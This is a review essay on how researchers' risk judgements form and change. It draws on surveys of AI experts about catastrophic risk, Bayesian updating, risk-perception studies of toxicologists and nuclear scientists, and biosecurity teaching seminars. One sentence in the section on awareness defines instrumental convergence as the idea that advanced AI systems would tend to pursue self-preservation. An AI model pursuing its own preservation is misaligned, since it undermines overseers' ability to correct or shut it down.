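# What Changes Researchers' Beliefs About the Risks of Their Own Work

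## What counts as changing a researcher's mind about risk

A researcher's risk judgement is their view of how likely and how severe a harm from some line of research would be, whether they express it as a number, a rating or a choice. Psychologists, ethicists, biosecurity specialists and, more recently, people who study the AI field have tried to measure these judgements, and often to change them. Much of this work concerns dual-use research, which has a good purpose but produces results or methods that someone could also use to cause harm. The attempts range from a five-minute reading to a university course or a long structured debate. Their results are hard to compare, partly because people mean different things by saying that a researcher "changed their mind".

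Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, was one of four principal investigators on the only funded grant for mirror cells (cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life). She now advises against that work. She changed her mind after talking with ecologists and immunologists, according to *Mirror Bacteria*, an article by the American Society for Microbiology. She and Glass, another synthetic biologist, have since argued in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria are not worth the risk.

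A written warning had much less effect on the AI experts Field (2025) surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. The 111 participants rated nine statements about AI safety. Those who continued then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again, but average ratings barely changed. One participant objected that the passage extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and added: "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that."

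Unlike Adamala, who gave up a research goal, Field's participants gave up nothing, but many of them already accepted part of the case before they read anything. Of all the participants, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of these experts agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still think that the people building the technology should watch for it.

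### Five outcomes that can move separately

Studies of researchers' attitudes often run together five things:

- Awareness is knowing that a risk, or an argument for it, exists at all.
- Probability is the chance a person gives to the harm, ideally for a stated event over a stated period.
- Priority is how much attention or money the risk deserves compared with other concerns.
- Responsibility is the sense that dealing with the risk is part of one's own job, and not only a job for regulators, employers or colleagues.
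- Conduct is what the person does: which projects they take up or drop, what they publish, where they agree to work.

Awareness is the easiest to overlook, because specialists seem likely to have it already. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it cannot show whether learning about the idea made people more concerned or whether people who were already concerned read more about it.

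A probability estimate means little unless the event and the conditions are specified. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which surveys experts over several rounds. In it, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, answering separate questions on probability, severity, responsibility and overall concern. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses) between 2025 and 2030. Assuming practical safeguards, they gave only five risks a chance that high. An expert who gave a lower probability in the second scenario had not changed their mind, because the two questions assumed different conditions.

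In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, support for AI safety research rose while the median estimate of the risk stayed the same. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the share of machine learning researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years, and it was 5% again in a larger 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). These medians hide wide disagreement (in 2022 a quarter of respondents answered 0%, while 48% said at least 10%), and each round drew its own set of respondents, so the figures do not track individuals. Even so, whether a campaigner saw a large success or none would have depended on which of the two questions they looked at.

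People can likewise become aware of a problem before they accept responsibility for it. Participants in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, largely agreed that the technology was already affecting society, for example through job losses and misinformation. They had far more trouble saying who should answer for the problems, and this included some developers. Other developers pushed back, and one argued that his peers could not shift the blame onto the data. Survey wording can also blur whether researchers accept responsibility, because a researcher can agree that "technical AI researchers" should be concerned without agreeing that they personally should be.

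Changes in conduct are the furthest from what most surveys ask about. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. A respondent could hold that opinion about the whole field without changing their own work. Similar worries can lead to different actions. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

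People's conduct can differ widely from their opinions. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Of the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors from other departments. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in how many said they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal.

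*Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) pooled experiments that had succeeded in raising people's sense of risk. The effect size (the gap between group averages divided by the spread of scores) was 0.31 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. At 0.23, the average person in the treated group scores above about 59% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect on behaviour was 0.45 when experimenters also convinced people that the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that, in reviews of a broad range of behaviours, intentions explain only 18 to 23% of the variation in what people do. These findings don't apply neatly to scientists, for whom the recommended action may be abandoning years of work. But they do suggest that a researcher who hears about a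 hazard and has no idea what to do differently will probably carry on.

### Updating, and why more worry is not the aim

Updating means changing a probability estimate in response to evidence or argument, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 10% chance that an engineered microbe could survive outside the laboratory, and tests it in a tray of soil. If the microbe can survive outside, the tray will show growth 60% of the time. If it cannot, contamination will still produce growth 20% of the time. Now picture 1,000 such microbes. A hundred can survive, and 60 of those show growth. Nine hundred cannot, and 180 of those show growth anyway. Of the 240 trays with growth, then, 60 hold a real survivor, and a biologist who sees growth should move from 10% to 25%:

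(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

The result depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is again a probability of 25%.

An empty tray should lower the estimate to 40 out of 760, or about 5%. The two possible estimates, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to exactly the 10% that the biologist started with. So a person who expects to be more worried whatever the tray shows is making a mistake, and should have raised their estimate before running the test.

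Arguments work in a similar way. If a skilled writer could produce an equally alarming essay whether or not the danger were real, the essay's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change a reader's beliefs. The sceptics in Field's survey may have reasoned this way. They may also have engaged in motivated reasoning, judging the evidence harshly because they disliked its implications. Field suggests that defensiveness could be part of the explanation. Unchanged ratings are compatible with both, so they don't by themselves show that researchers are closed-minded.

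A good intervention leaves people with more accurate beliefs, and for some of them that will mean less concern. Organisers who know something their audience does not can reasonably expect worry to rise on average, as it might when an immunologist talks to chemists about infection, but they cannot take the rise as proof of success. Excessive alarm also does harm, and Field mentions missed opportunities as one example. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, several of whom had long hoped to create them, allowed for the possibility that they would become less concerned. According to a statement from the University of Pittsburgh, their conclusion stands unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

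A forecaster's accuracy is easy to check for frequent events, because events they call 10% likely should happen about one time in ten. That check is impossible for human extinction, so studies of beliefs about rare catastrophes must rely on indirect signs of accuracy, such as whether people respond to reassuring evidence as readily as to alarming evidence.

The distinction between informing and persuading matters for the same reason. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) defines persuading as getting an audience to follow the communicator's opinion, and informing as giving people the evidence to weigh for themselves. The study tested the advice in *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020): inform without trying to persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose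 uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. British adults who read a persuasive text about nuclear power supported nuclear power more than those who read a balanced one, but rated their text as less trustworthy. Someone who measured only opinion would have concluded that the persuasive text was better.

A companion experiment on covid vaccines found no difference in people's intention to get vaccinated, but readers who started out doubtful trusted the balanced text more and mentally argued with it less. The participants were members of the public, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that sceptical scientists would react the same way.

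### How studies measure change, and what spoils the measurement

The simplest design is to ask people the same questions before and after an event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did this at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which looks like a 20-point increase, although 54 of the 89 people in the analysis did not change their answer. The apparent size of a group's shift can therefore depend heavily on whether one reports the mean or the median.

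Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift. This is strong evidence that the answers did not drift up and down at random, but it has no bearing on whether the new answers are closer to the truth.

The design has well-known weaknesses, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge several. About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys. There was also a selection effect, because people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title differ from those who stay at home. Attendees' median estimate before the talk was around 50%, against 5% for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Attendees may have wanted to please the speaker, Soares, and anonymous polling reduces that pressure without removing it. There was no control group of similar people who skipped the talk or heard a different one, so nobody knows how much answers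 would have shifted anyway. There was also no follow-up to show how long the shift lasted.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. If chance decides who reads what, the groups should be alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the reading or from luck. Field assigned the four passages at random and used a news article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI as the baseline. But only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or around 22 per passage. That is enough to detect a large difference between passages, but quite possibly too few to detect a modest one.

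Random assignment also doesn't correct for who agrees to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer, objecting that they took existential risk as their starting point. If many sceptics did the same, the published numbers would be too high.

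AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods has a fairly good reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried, the median would still be 5%. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, so the result cannot be due to enthusiasts. Refusals like Dietterich's are harder to count, since only 15% of those contacted took part. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that people's opinions might explain a tenth of non-responses, which would shift the median very little.

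All of these studies rely on self-reports. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) also used purchase records. It divided 1,332 philosophy students into a group that studied the ethics of eating meat and a control group that studied charitable giving. Each student was assigned one article, a 50-minute discussion and an optional video. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the control group. Schwitzgebel, thinking of the ethics professors, had predicted no detectable change in purchases, while his co-authors had predicted a drop.

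The assignment was only partly random, and the teaching assistants picked their own topics. All those who taught the meat sections were vegetarians, so their example may have mattered more than the arguments. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, found a similar pattern. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases, with no change in a comparison group. Students' behavior followed their opinions, at least in the short run. But students buy lunch several times a week and a till records each choice, whereas a scientist may have to decide whether to drop a project only once in a career.

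Any attempt to change researchers' judgements therefore raises the same questions. What did people try, and did they set out to inform or to persuade? Who changed their minds, out of how many who could have taken part? How much did they change, and on which of the five outcomes? Did the change last for months or years, or did anyone check? Did the researchers then act differently? Adamala's story is better evidence on the last question than any survey. It is much weaker evidence on who changed their minds, because one scientist's account cannot show how many others heard the same arguments and carried on.

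## How scientists judge hazards in their own field

The number of deaths a hazard causes explains only part of how risky people think it is. Starting in the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, how well scientists understand the danger and whether one accident could kill many people. Most of these qualities clustered into two dimensions, which Slovic called "dread risk", for hazards that are uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and often fatal, and "unknown risk", for hazards that are new, invisible and slow to cause harm. Laypeople judged a hazard riskier the more they dreaded it, while how unknown it was mattered less. When members of the League of Women Voters ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first.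 Fifteen risk experts put it twentieth, and their ratings followed annual death tolls much more closely than the League members' ratings did.

Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that emotion, worldviews and values influence how scientists judge risk, as they do for everyone else, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Researchers studying a new technology are often working at those limits.

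### Feeling, memory and motive

The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a danger by how much they like the thing that poses it. Psychologists suspected it because people who rate an activity as beneficial also tend to rate it as safe. The two need not go together, and if anything societies tolerate dangerous activities mainly when they are useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues had participants give their ratings under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse link between risk and benefit grew stronger. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, 2009) describes a second test, in which people who read about the benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives, came to see it as less risky.

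Specialists show a similar pattern. Slovic, MacGregor, Malmfors and Purchase asked 97 British toxicologists for quick good-or-bad ratings of 30 chemicals, and then for the risk from a tiny exposure to each, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Every risk rating should have been close to zero, but 95 of the 97 tended to see more risk in the chemicals they liked less (the median correlation was −0.50). Knowledge may explain some of this, since toxicologists presumably have good reasons to dislike dioxin, but those reasons have little bearing on a dose that small.

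People also judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called availability. In an experiment they published in 1973, people listened to lists of 39 names. One list mixed 19 famous women with 20 less famous men, and others mixed 19 famous men with 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

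The availability heuristic, judging risk by how easily examples come to mind, could mislead a scientist with a clean safety record. A laboratory with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one. If the annual risk is 0.1%, that chance is 98%. Twenty years without an accident are therefore only weak evidence that a laboratory has the lower risk (a likelihood ratio of 1.2), but a researcher with no accident to remember may feel much surer of it than the evidence justifies.

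Motivated reasoning is harder to demonstrate, because people who want a conclusion to be true often have other reasons to believe it. Ziva Kunda addressed this problem in a 1987 study in which students read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, whom the supposed danger did not threaten, which suggests that the women who consumed a lot were not sceptical merely because they knew more about coffee.

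### Toxicologists and their employers

In a 1992 study, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil (the same person as Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic, gives a short version of the study. The residents tended to treat any exposure to a carcinogen as dangerous, whereas the toxicologists considered the dose. But the toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal tests, which their field relies on, can predict harm to humans. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

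Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues ran similar surveys in Canada and Britain. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports 150 replies from the 490 members of the Canadian society, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) reports 312 from the 857 members of the British one. The table shows how many agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and how many agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in humans.

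| Survey | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | Animal reactions predict human reactions | 68% | 72% | 68% |
| Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | Animal reactions predict human reactions | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| Britain | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 30% | 39% | 35% |

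British toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did, except when the test had found cancer. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but trust also fell by 15 points for cancer findings among British government toxicologists, who had no product to defend. There is also a credible technical reason for the drop. Of the British respondents, 86% thought that animal studies overestimate the cancer risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. People who test products for a living may be more aware of this.

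The gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Each Canadian group had only 37 to 60 people, so a gap of 16 points could be due to chance. All three surveys found a gap in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than either of the later two alone. But Slovic and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in all three, which is that the groups differed in more than their employers' interests. Toxicologists in industry had more experience of product testing, while academics had less experience of risk assessment. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry staff, and women gave higher risk ratings for almost every hazard. The different mix of men and women can't explain much of the difference in the table, though. Even if women were 20 points more likely than men to agree with the cancer statement,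 it would produce a gap of only 3 points.

The British ratings of individual hazards make a purely financial explanation less plausible. Academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry staff to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, which is consistent with people defending their employer's products. But the gap was also over 15 points for alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors. A chemical company has little reason to care what its toxicologists think of suntanning, so industry staff may be less worried about risks in general.

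The Canadian data also suggest that toxicologists have a general disposition to see risks as high or low. Those who rated one hazard high tended to rate others high, even for pairs as unrelated as nuclear power and street drugs (the correlation was 0.32). Respondents also read a table of results from four studies of an unnamed chemical in rats and mice, and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people matched the official expert panel on all four. Their judgments were associated with factors unrelated to the study results. Respondents who saw stronger evidence of cancer were more likely to be women and to think nuclear power plants a high risk to society.

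Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, found that senior managers at a large British chemical company, who have a more direct stake in sales, judged the risks to be even lower than the British toxicologists did. But the study included only nineteen managers, all from that one company.

### Nuclear waste, nanotechnology and AI

A much larger survey, Barke and Jenkins-Smith's *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste, by both discipline and employer. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

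The difference between disciplines doesn't show which group was right, since a biologist may know more about what radiation does to tissue and an engineer more about whether a container will leak. The life scientists also saw greater environmental risk overall and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who have not consented, so the groups differed in values as well as training.

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, give more detail on what appear to be the same scientists, members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. About two thirds of those who received the questionnaire returned it. A quarter of the scientists thought permanent storage of nuclear waste posed "a lot of" or "extreme" risk, compared with 56% of the public in the two states. (Sandia National Laboratories,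 which does nuclear weapons research in New Mexico, paid for the study.)

The survey also tested people's knowledge of radiation. Respondents said whether man-made radiation had created new species, whether it affects the body differently from natural radiation and whether the body can repair radiation damage. Scientists averaged 2.3 correct answers out of three and the public 0.9. Within every group surveyed, people with higher scores saw less risk. Among scientists, the link remained after controlling for age, ideology, trust and many attitudes, but it was weak. A score one standard deviation higher went with perceived risk less than a tenth of a standard deviation lower. The analysis may understate the role of knowledge because it also controlled for the belief that the only solution is to stop producing waste, which is close to believing that waste is dangerous.

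The test had a bigger flaw, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. The correct answer to all three questions was the reassuring one (no new species, no special harm from man-made radiation, and the body can repair damage). Someone who knew nothing but felt relaxed about radiation would have scored well. A fair test would have included some questions whose correct answers were alarming.

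The same scientists said they would respond fairly evenly to good and bad news. 81% said they were likely to change their view if a neutral source reported that nuclear waste was more dangerous than they had thought, and 74% said so if the source reported that it was less dangerous. The difference was larger for the public and for members of an environmental group. One scientist wrote in the margin that overestimating a risk does less harm than underestimating it. That justifies taking precautions, but not believing bad news more readily than good news. The scientists were also predicting how they would respond to hypothetical news, and people who engage in motivated reasoning rarely expect to do so.

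Researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, were more worried than the public about some risks of their field. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 363 highly cited nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 American adults the same questions. The public was more concerned about five of seven possible harms, including lost privacy and lost jobs. The researchers were more concerned about the other two, pollution and harm to human health. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanotechnology Survey* (2007), 20% of scientists and 15% of the public expected new forms of pollution, and over 30% of scientists and 20% of the public expected risks to human health.

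Five points is a small gap in samples of this size, but the difference on health is fairly convincing. Scheufele and colleagues point out that scientists had been debating the lack of safety research for some time, while the press had paid little attention. Although the researchers had built careers in nanotechnology, they worried more than outsiders about the harms their colleagues were discussing. It may have helped that the usual proposed remedy was more research, which threatens a scientist's livelihood much less than a ban would.

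Like the nanotechnology researchers, AI experts are optimistic overall but not about every issue. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of about 1,000 American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than the public (66%). Views again differed by employer, with about six in ten experts at universities having little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. Experts had to weigh good against harm to answer the question about AI's overall effect, so they could answer optimistically and still forecast a real chance of catastrophe, as many AI researchers do.

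### How solid is the contrast with the public?

The evidence for Slovic's famous comparison of experts with laypeople was thin. Rowe and Wright, in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies on the subject and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect risk ratings. In the toxicology surveys, for example, 77% of the Canadian respondents were men, and in the American survey men and more educated people were less worried about chemicals even among the public.

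Accuracy is the more important of the two claims, but Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, could find only one earlier test of it. In that test, 15 experts from different fields estimated the number of deaths from various causes more accurately than laypeople did. Wright, Bolger and Rowe ran their own test with insurance underwriters and university students, and both groups ranked lethal events by likelihood quite well.

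The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected to the theory as well as the samples. His *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that novelty matters little, that researchers have measured dread badly and that Slovic's model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He thinks experts see risks much as the public does, except that they judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it.

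Rowe and Wright's criticism most weakens the claim that experts in general are calmer and more accurate than the public. It does less to weaken the evidence for differences between scientists with different employers, because those comparisons don't involve the public and the nuclear waste survey was large. Sjöberg's exception is the most relevant case for researchers who assess their own work.

### Knowledge, self-selection and interest

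People close to a technology might rate its risks lower for at least three reasons. They may know more about it, they may have entered the field because it never worried them much, or they may have something to lose, such as a salary, a grant or a reputation. Biologists who think their own laboratories are unlikely to cause harm could have any or all of these reasons.

If knowledge explains how experts judge risk, they should be calm about small hazards and worried about large ones. A study of Swedish nuclear waste experts by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, summarised in CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), found something like this. The experts rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but they thought radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, was as risky as the public did. Radon is a major cause of lung cancer, so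 they may have been right. But the nuclear industry does not produce radon, so an expert protecting the industry would have given the same answers. Nanotechnology is better evidence for the knowledge explanation, because people working in the field had a reason to play down its health risks and did not.

Self-selection is consistent with the toxicologists' relaxed attitude to suntanning as well as chemicals. It can also occur when researchers leave a field. Suppose that 20 of the 100 researchers in a field put the chance of a disaster at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If half of the more worried group leaves, the average among those who remain falls to about 8%, although nobody has changed their mind. Kate Adamala stopped trying to build mirror cells because of the danger, so a survey of people trying to build them would no longer include her.

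Asking scientists whether their interests affect their judgement is unlikely to establish whether they do. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee surveyed 105 trainee doctors in the United States for *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), and 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing. Only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected, so at least 45% must have thought they were less susceptible than their colleagues. Some of them may have been right about themselves, but if most doctors were immune, they were wrong about their colleagues. A scientist who denies being influenced by funding may likewise be sincere but mistaken.

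Even a very large survey cannot separate the three explanations if it questions each person only once. Separating them would take a study that followed the same people for years, starting before they chose a speciality. If future toxicologists were already less worried than their classmates at 18, that would be self-selection. If their ratings fell during training, and fell most among those who learned most, knowledge would be the more likely cause, especially if the same training raised their ratings of hazards that are worse than they look. If ratings changed when people changed employer, and only for hazards the new employer had a stake in, interest would be the best explanation.

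Some funding bodies already choose between equally good grant proposals by lottery, which would allow an even cleaner test of whether funding lowers researchers' estimates of risk. If winners rated the risks of their proposed research lower than losers did a month after the lottery, when the winners would have had little time to learn from doing the work, the money would be the most plausible reason.

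## Teaching biologists about misuse of their work

Since 2001, governments have largely worked on the assumption that biologists overlook the misuse of their research because nobody has told them about it, and that teaching should therefore help. Dando (2008) notes in *Building a BTWC Education Module for Life Scientists* that members of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty banning biological weapons, had already called for such teaching at their review conferences in 1986, 1991 and 1996.

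Two events in 2001 made the matter more urgent. Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that a mousepox virus with an added gene killed even vaccinated mice. Security specialists worried that the same change might make smallpox deadlier. Later that year someone posted anthrax to American media offices and the Senate. The first new laws controlled who could hold dangerous microbes. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts how policymakers then began to worry about published knowledge too.

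Many scientists opposed restrictions on publishing, but some feared that governments would impose them if researchers did nothing. Scientific bodies therefore favoured self-policing. In 2003 a group of 32 journal editors agreed to look out for papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits, and a US National Academies report proposed reviewing seven kinds of risky experiment in advance. Scientists can police themselves only if they can recognise a problem, so the report's first recommendation was to educate them. Governments also had few alternatives. Talks on a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention had failed in 2001 (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024, *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*).

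Self-policing flagged few papers. According to Rappert, the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of the 74,000 biology papers it received between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. Dangerous papers may be that rare, or authors and reviewers may not have known what to look for.

### Rappert and Dando's seminars

Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, of the University of Bradford's peace studies department, ran seminars to find out how much biologists knew about misuse and to teach them more. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*, by Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, describes the first 51, which reached about 1,500 people between 2004 and 2006. About half took place in Britain, and the rest in the United States, South Africa, the Netherlands, Finland and Germany. By late 2007 Dando counted some 90 seminars in 13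 countries. The National Research Council's *Current Conditions* (2011), a chapter of its report on dual-use education, gives a later total of more than 130, for some 2,500 academics in 15 countries.

In Britain the presenters used departments' regular research seminars, which staff were supposed to attend. This brought in people who would never have signed up for a talk on biological weapons. An average of 25 people came to each seminar. The presenters showed slides about real experiments and policies, asked a question, and let the audience argue. They asked whether there are experiments nobody should do, whether some results are better left unpublished, and whether it makes sense to review projects for security risks before they start. They mostly kept their own opinions to themselves, because sharing them tended to shut down discussion.

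Few participants seemed familiar with the treaty or with the debate about misuse, and few regarded bioterrorism as a substantial threat. In most groups, fewer than one person in ten had heard of the mousepox experiment, which security specialists often cite. Across 24 British seminars, only 19 people (about 3% of the audience, based on average attendance) mentioned any relevant fact that the presenters had not supplied, and three of them got it wrong. The number who knew something was probably higher, because many people never spoke.

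Participants' most persistent objection was that if one laboratory did not do an experiment or publish it, another would. They also argued that openness helps to fight disease, that a paper rarely contains enough detail for someone to repeat the work easily, and that nobody can foresee how others will use a result. Some said that terrorists would get round any review system and that British universities were not the places to worry about. In three of the South African seminars, participants called bioterrorism an American preoccupation.

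The argument that someone else would eventually publish a dangerous method is weaker than it sounds, because a delay of several years could leave time to develop a vaccine. Research also depends on funding, which the presenters illustrated with a slide comparing the money for many tropical diseases with the much larger sums for likely biological weapons. It is also inconsistent to defend an experiment as vital for medicine while dismissing its dangers as inevitable. If the result will appear whoever does the work, the scientist who publishes it first deserves no more credit for the benefits than blame for the harms.

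American participants knew more about biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse) than audiences elsewhere did, but they gave broadly the same answers. Nearly all the American institutions received money for biodefence research, so an interest in that work may have offset any effect of this knowledge.

The audience at one of the last British seminars was mostly first-year biology students, and unlike earlier audiences, they leaned clearly towards limiting publication, giving up some lines of research and imposing oversight. They had no grants or papers to lose, but they also knew less about how hard it is to repeat an experiment from a published description. Their reaction could reflect independence or inexperience, and it was only one seminar.

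Rappert and colleagues conclude that the seminars raised awareness effectively but not efficiently. The seminars must have raised awareness in a minimal sense, since participants who had never heard of the mousepox experiment learned of it. But the researchers report no before-and-after survey, and they kept changing the questions to draw out participants' reasoning. The changes probably improved the discussions, but together with the lack of a survey, they make it impossible to say how many participants changed their minds.

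### What evaluations of later courses measured

Universities were slow to teach the subject. The National Research Council cites a survey of 142 life science courses at European universities, which found that only three of the courses offered an optional module devoted to biosecurity. Similar surveys found three such modules among 197 degree courses in Japan and none among 35 biosafety and bioethics courses in Israel.

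Where teaching did exist, organisers tended to evaluate it by asking people their opinion of it. Developers revised a half-hour American online module after comments from students, teachers and members of biosafety committees. Feedback on trials in Italy of the Bradford group's teaching material suggested that half the students wanted more. Such comments can help improve a course, but they do not show whether anyone judges an experiment differently after taking the course.

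*Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* describes a biosafety workshop for Thai laboratories in which participants took the same knowledge test before and after. They had to define terms such as "biosafety" and "biosecurity", which a person can learn to do without changing their estimate of any risk.

Other organisers count participants. Millett and colleagues report that more than 6,000 people have taken a free online biosecurity course that began in 2018. The National Research Council's *Gaps, Needs, and Potential Remedies* (2011) distinguishes outputs, such as attendance, from outcomes, meaning what students learn or do differently. Participants at the workshop behind the report worried that funders' demands for figures led organisers to measure whatever was easiest.

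No description of these evaluations mentions a control group or a second round of questions months later. Better studies may exist, but as recently as 2024 Millett and colleagues wrote that the lasting impact of biosecurity teaching had been difficult to assess. After two decades of seminars and courses, there is very little evidence on whether they change biologists' risk judgements, or for how long. Research ethics teaching has a much larger literature, including analyses that pool the results of many studies. Rappert and Dando could have run a basic test cheaply by randomly choosing half the departments they visited to answer a questionnaire before the seminar, giving the other half the same questionnaire afterwards, and comparing the answers.

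In *The dual-use education gap* (2022), Millett and colleagues report a survey that took the student synthetic biology competition iGEM as a case study. Only 41% of respondents understood the term "dual-use". But more than half said that their university did not teach the subject, so the low awareness does not show that courses fail, because many respondents had never taken one.

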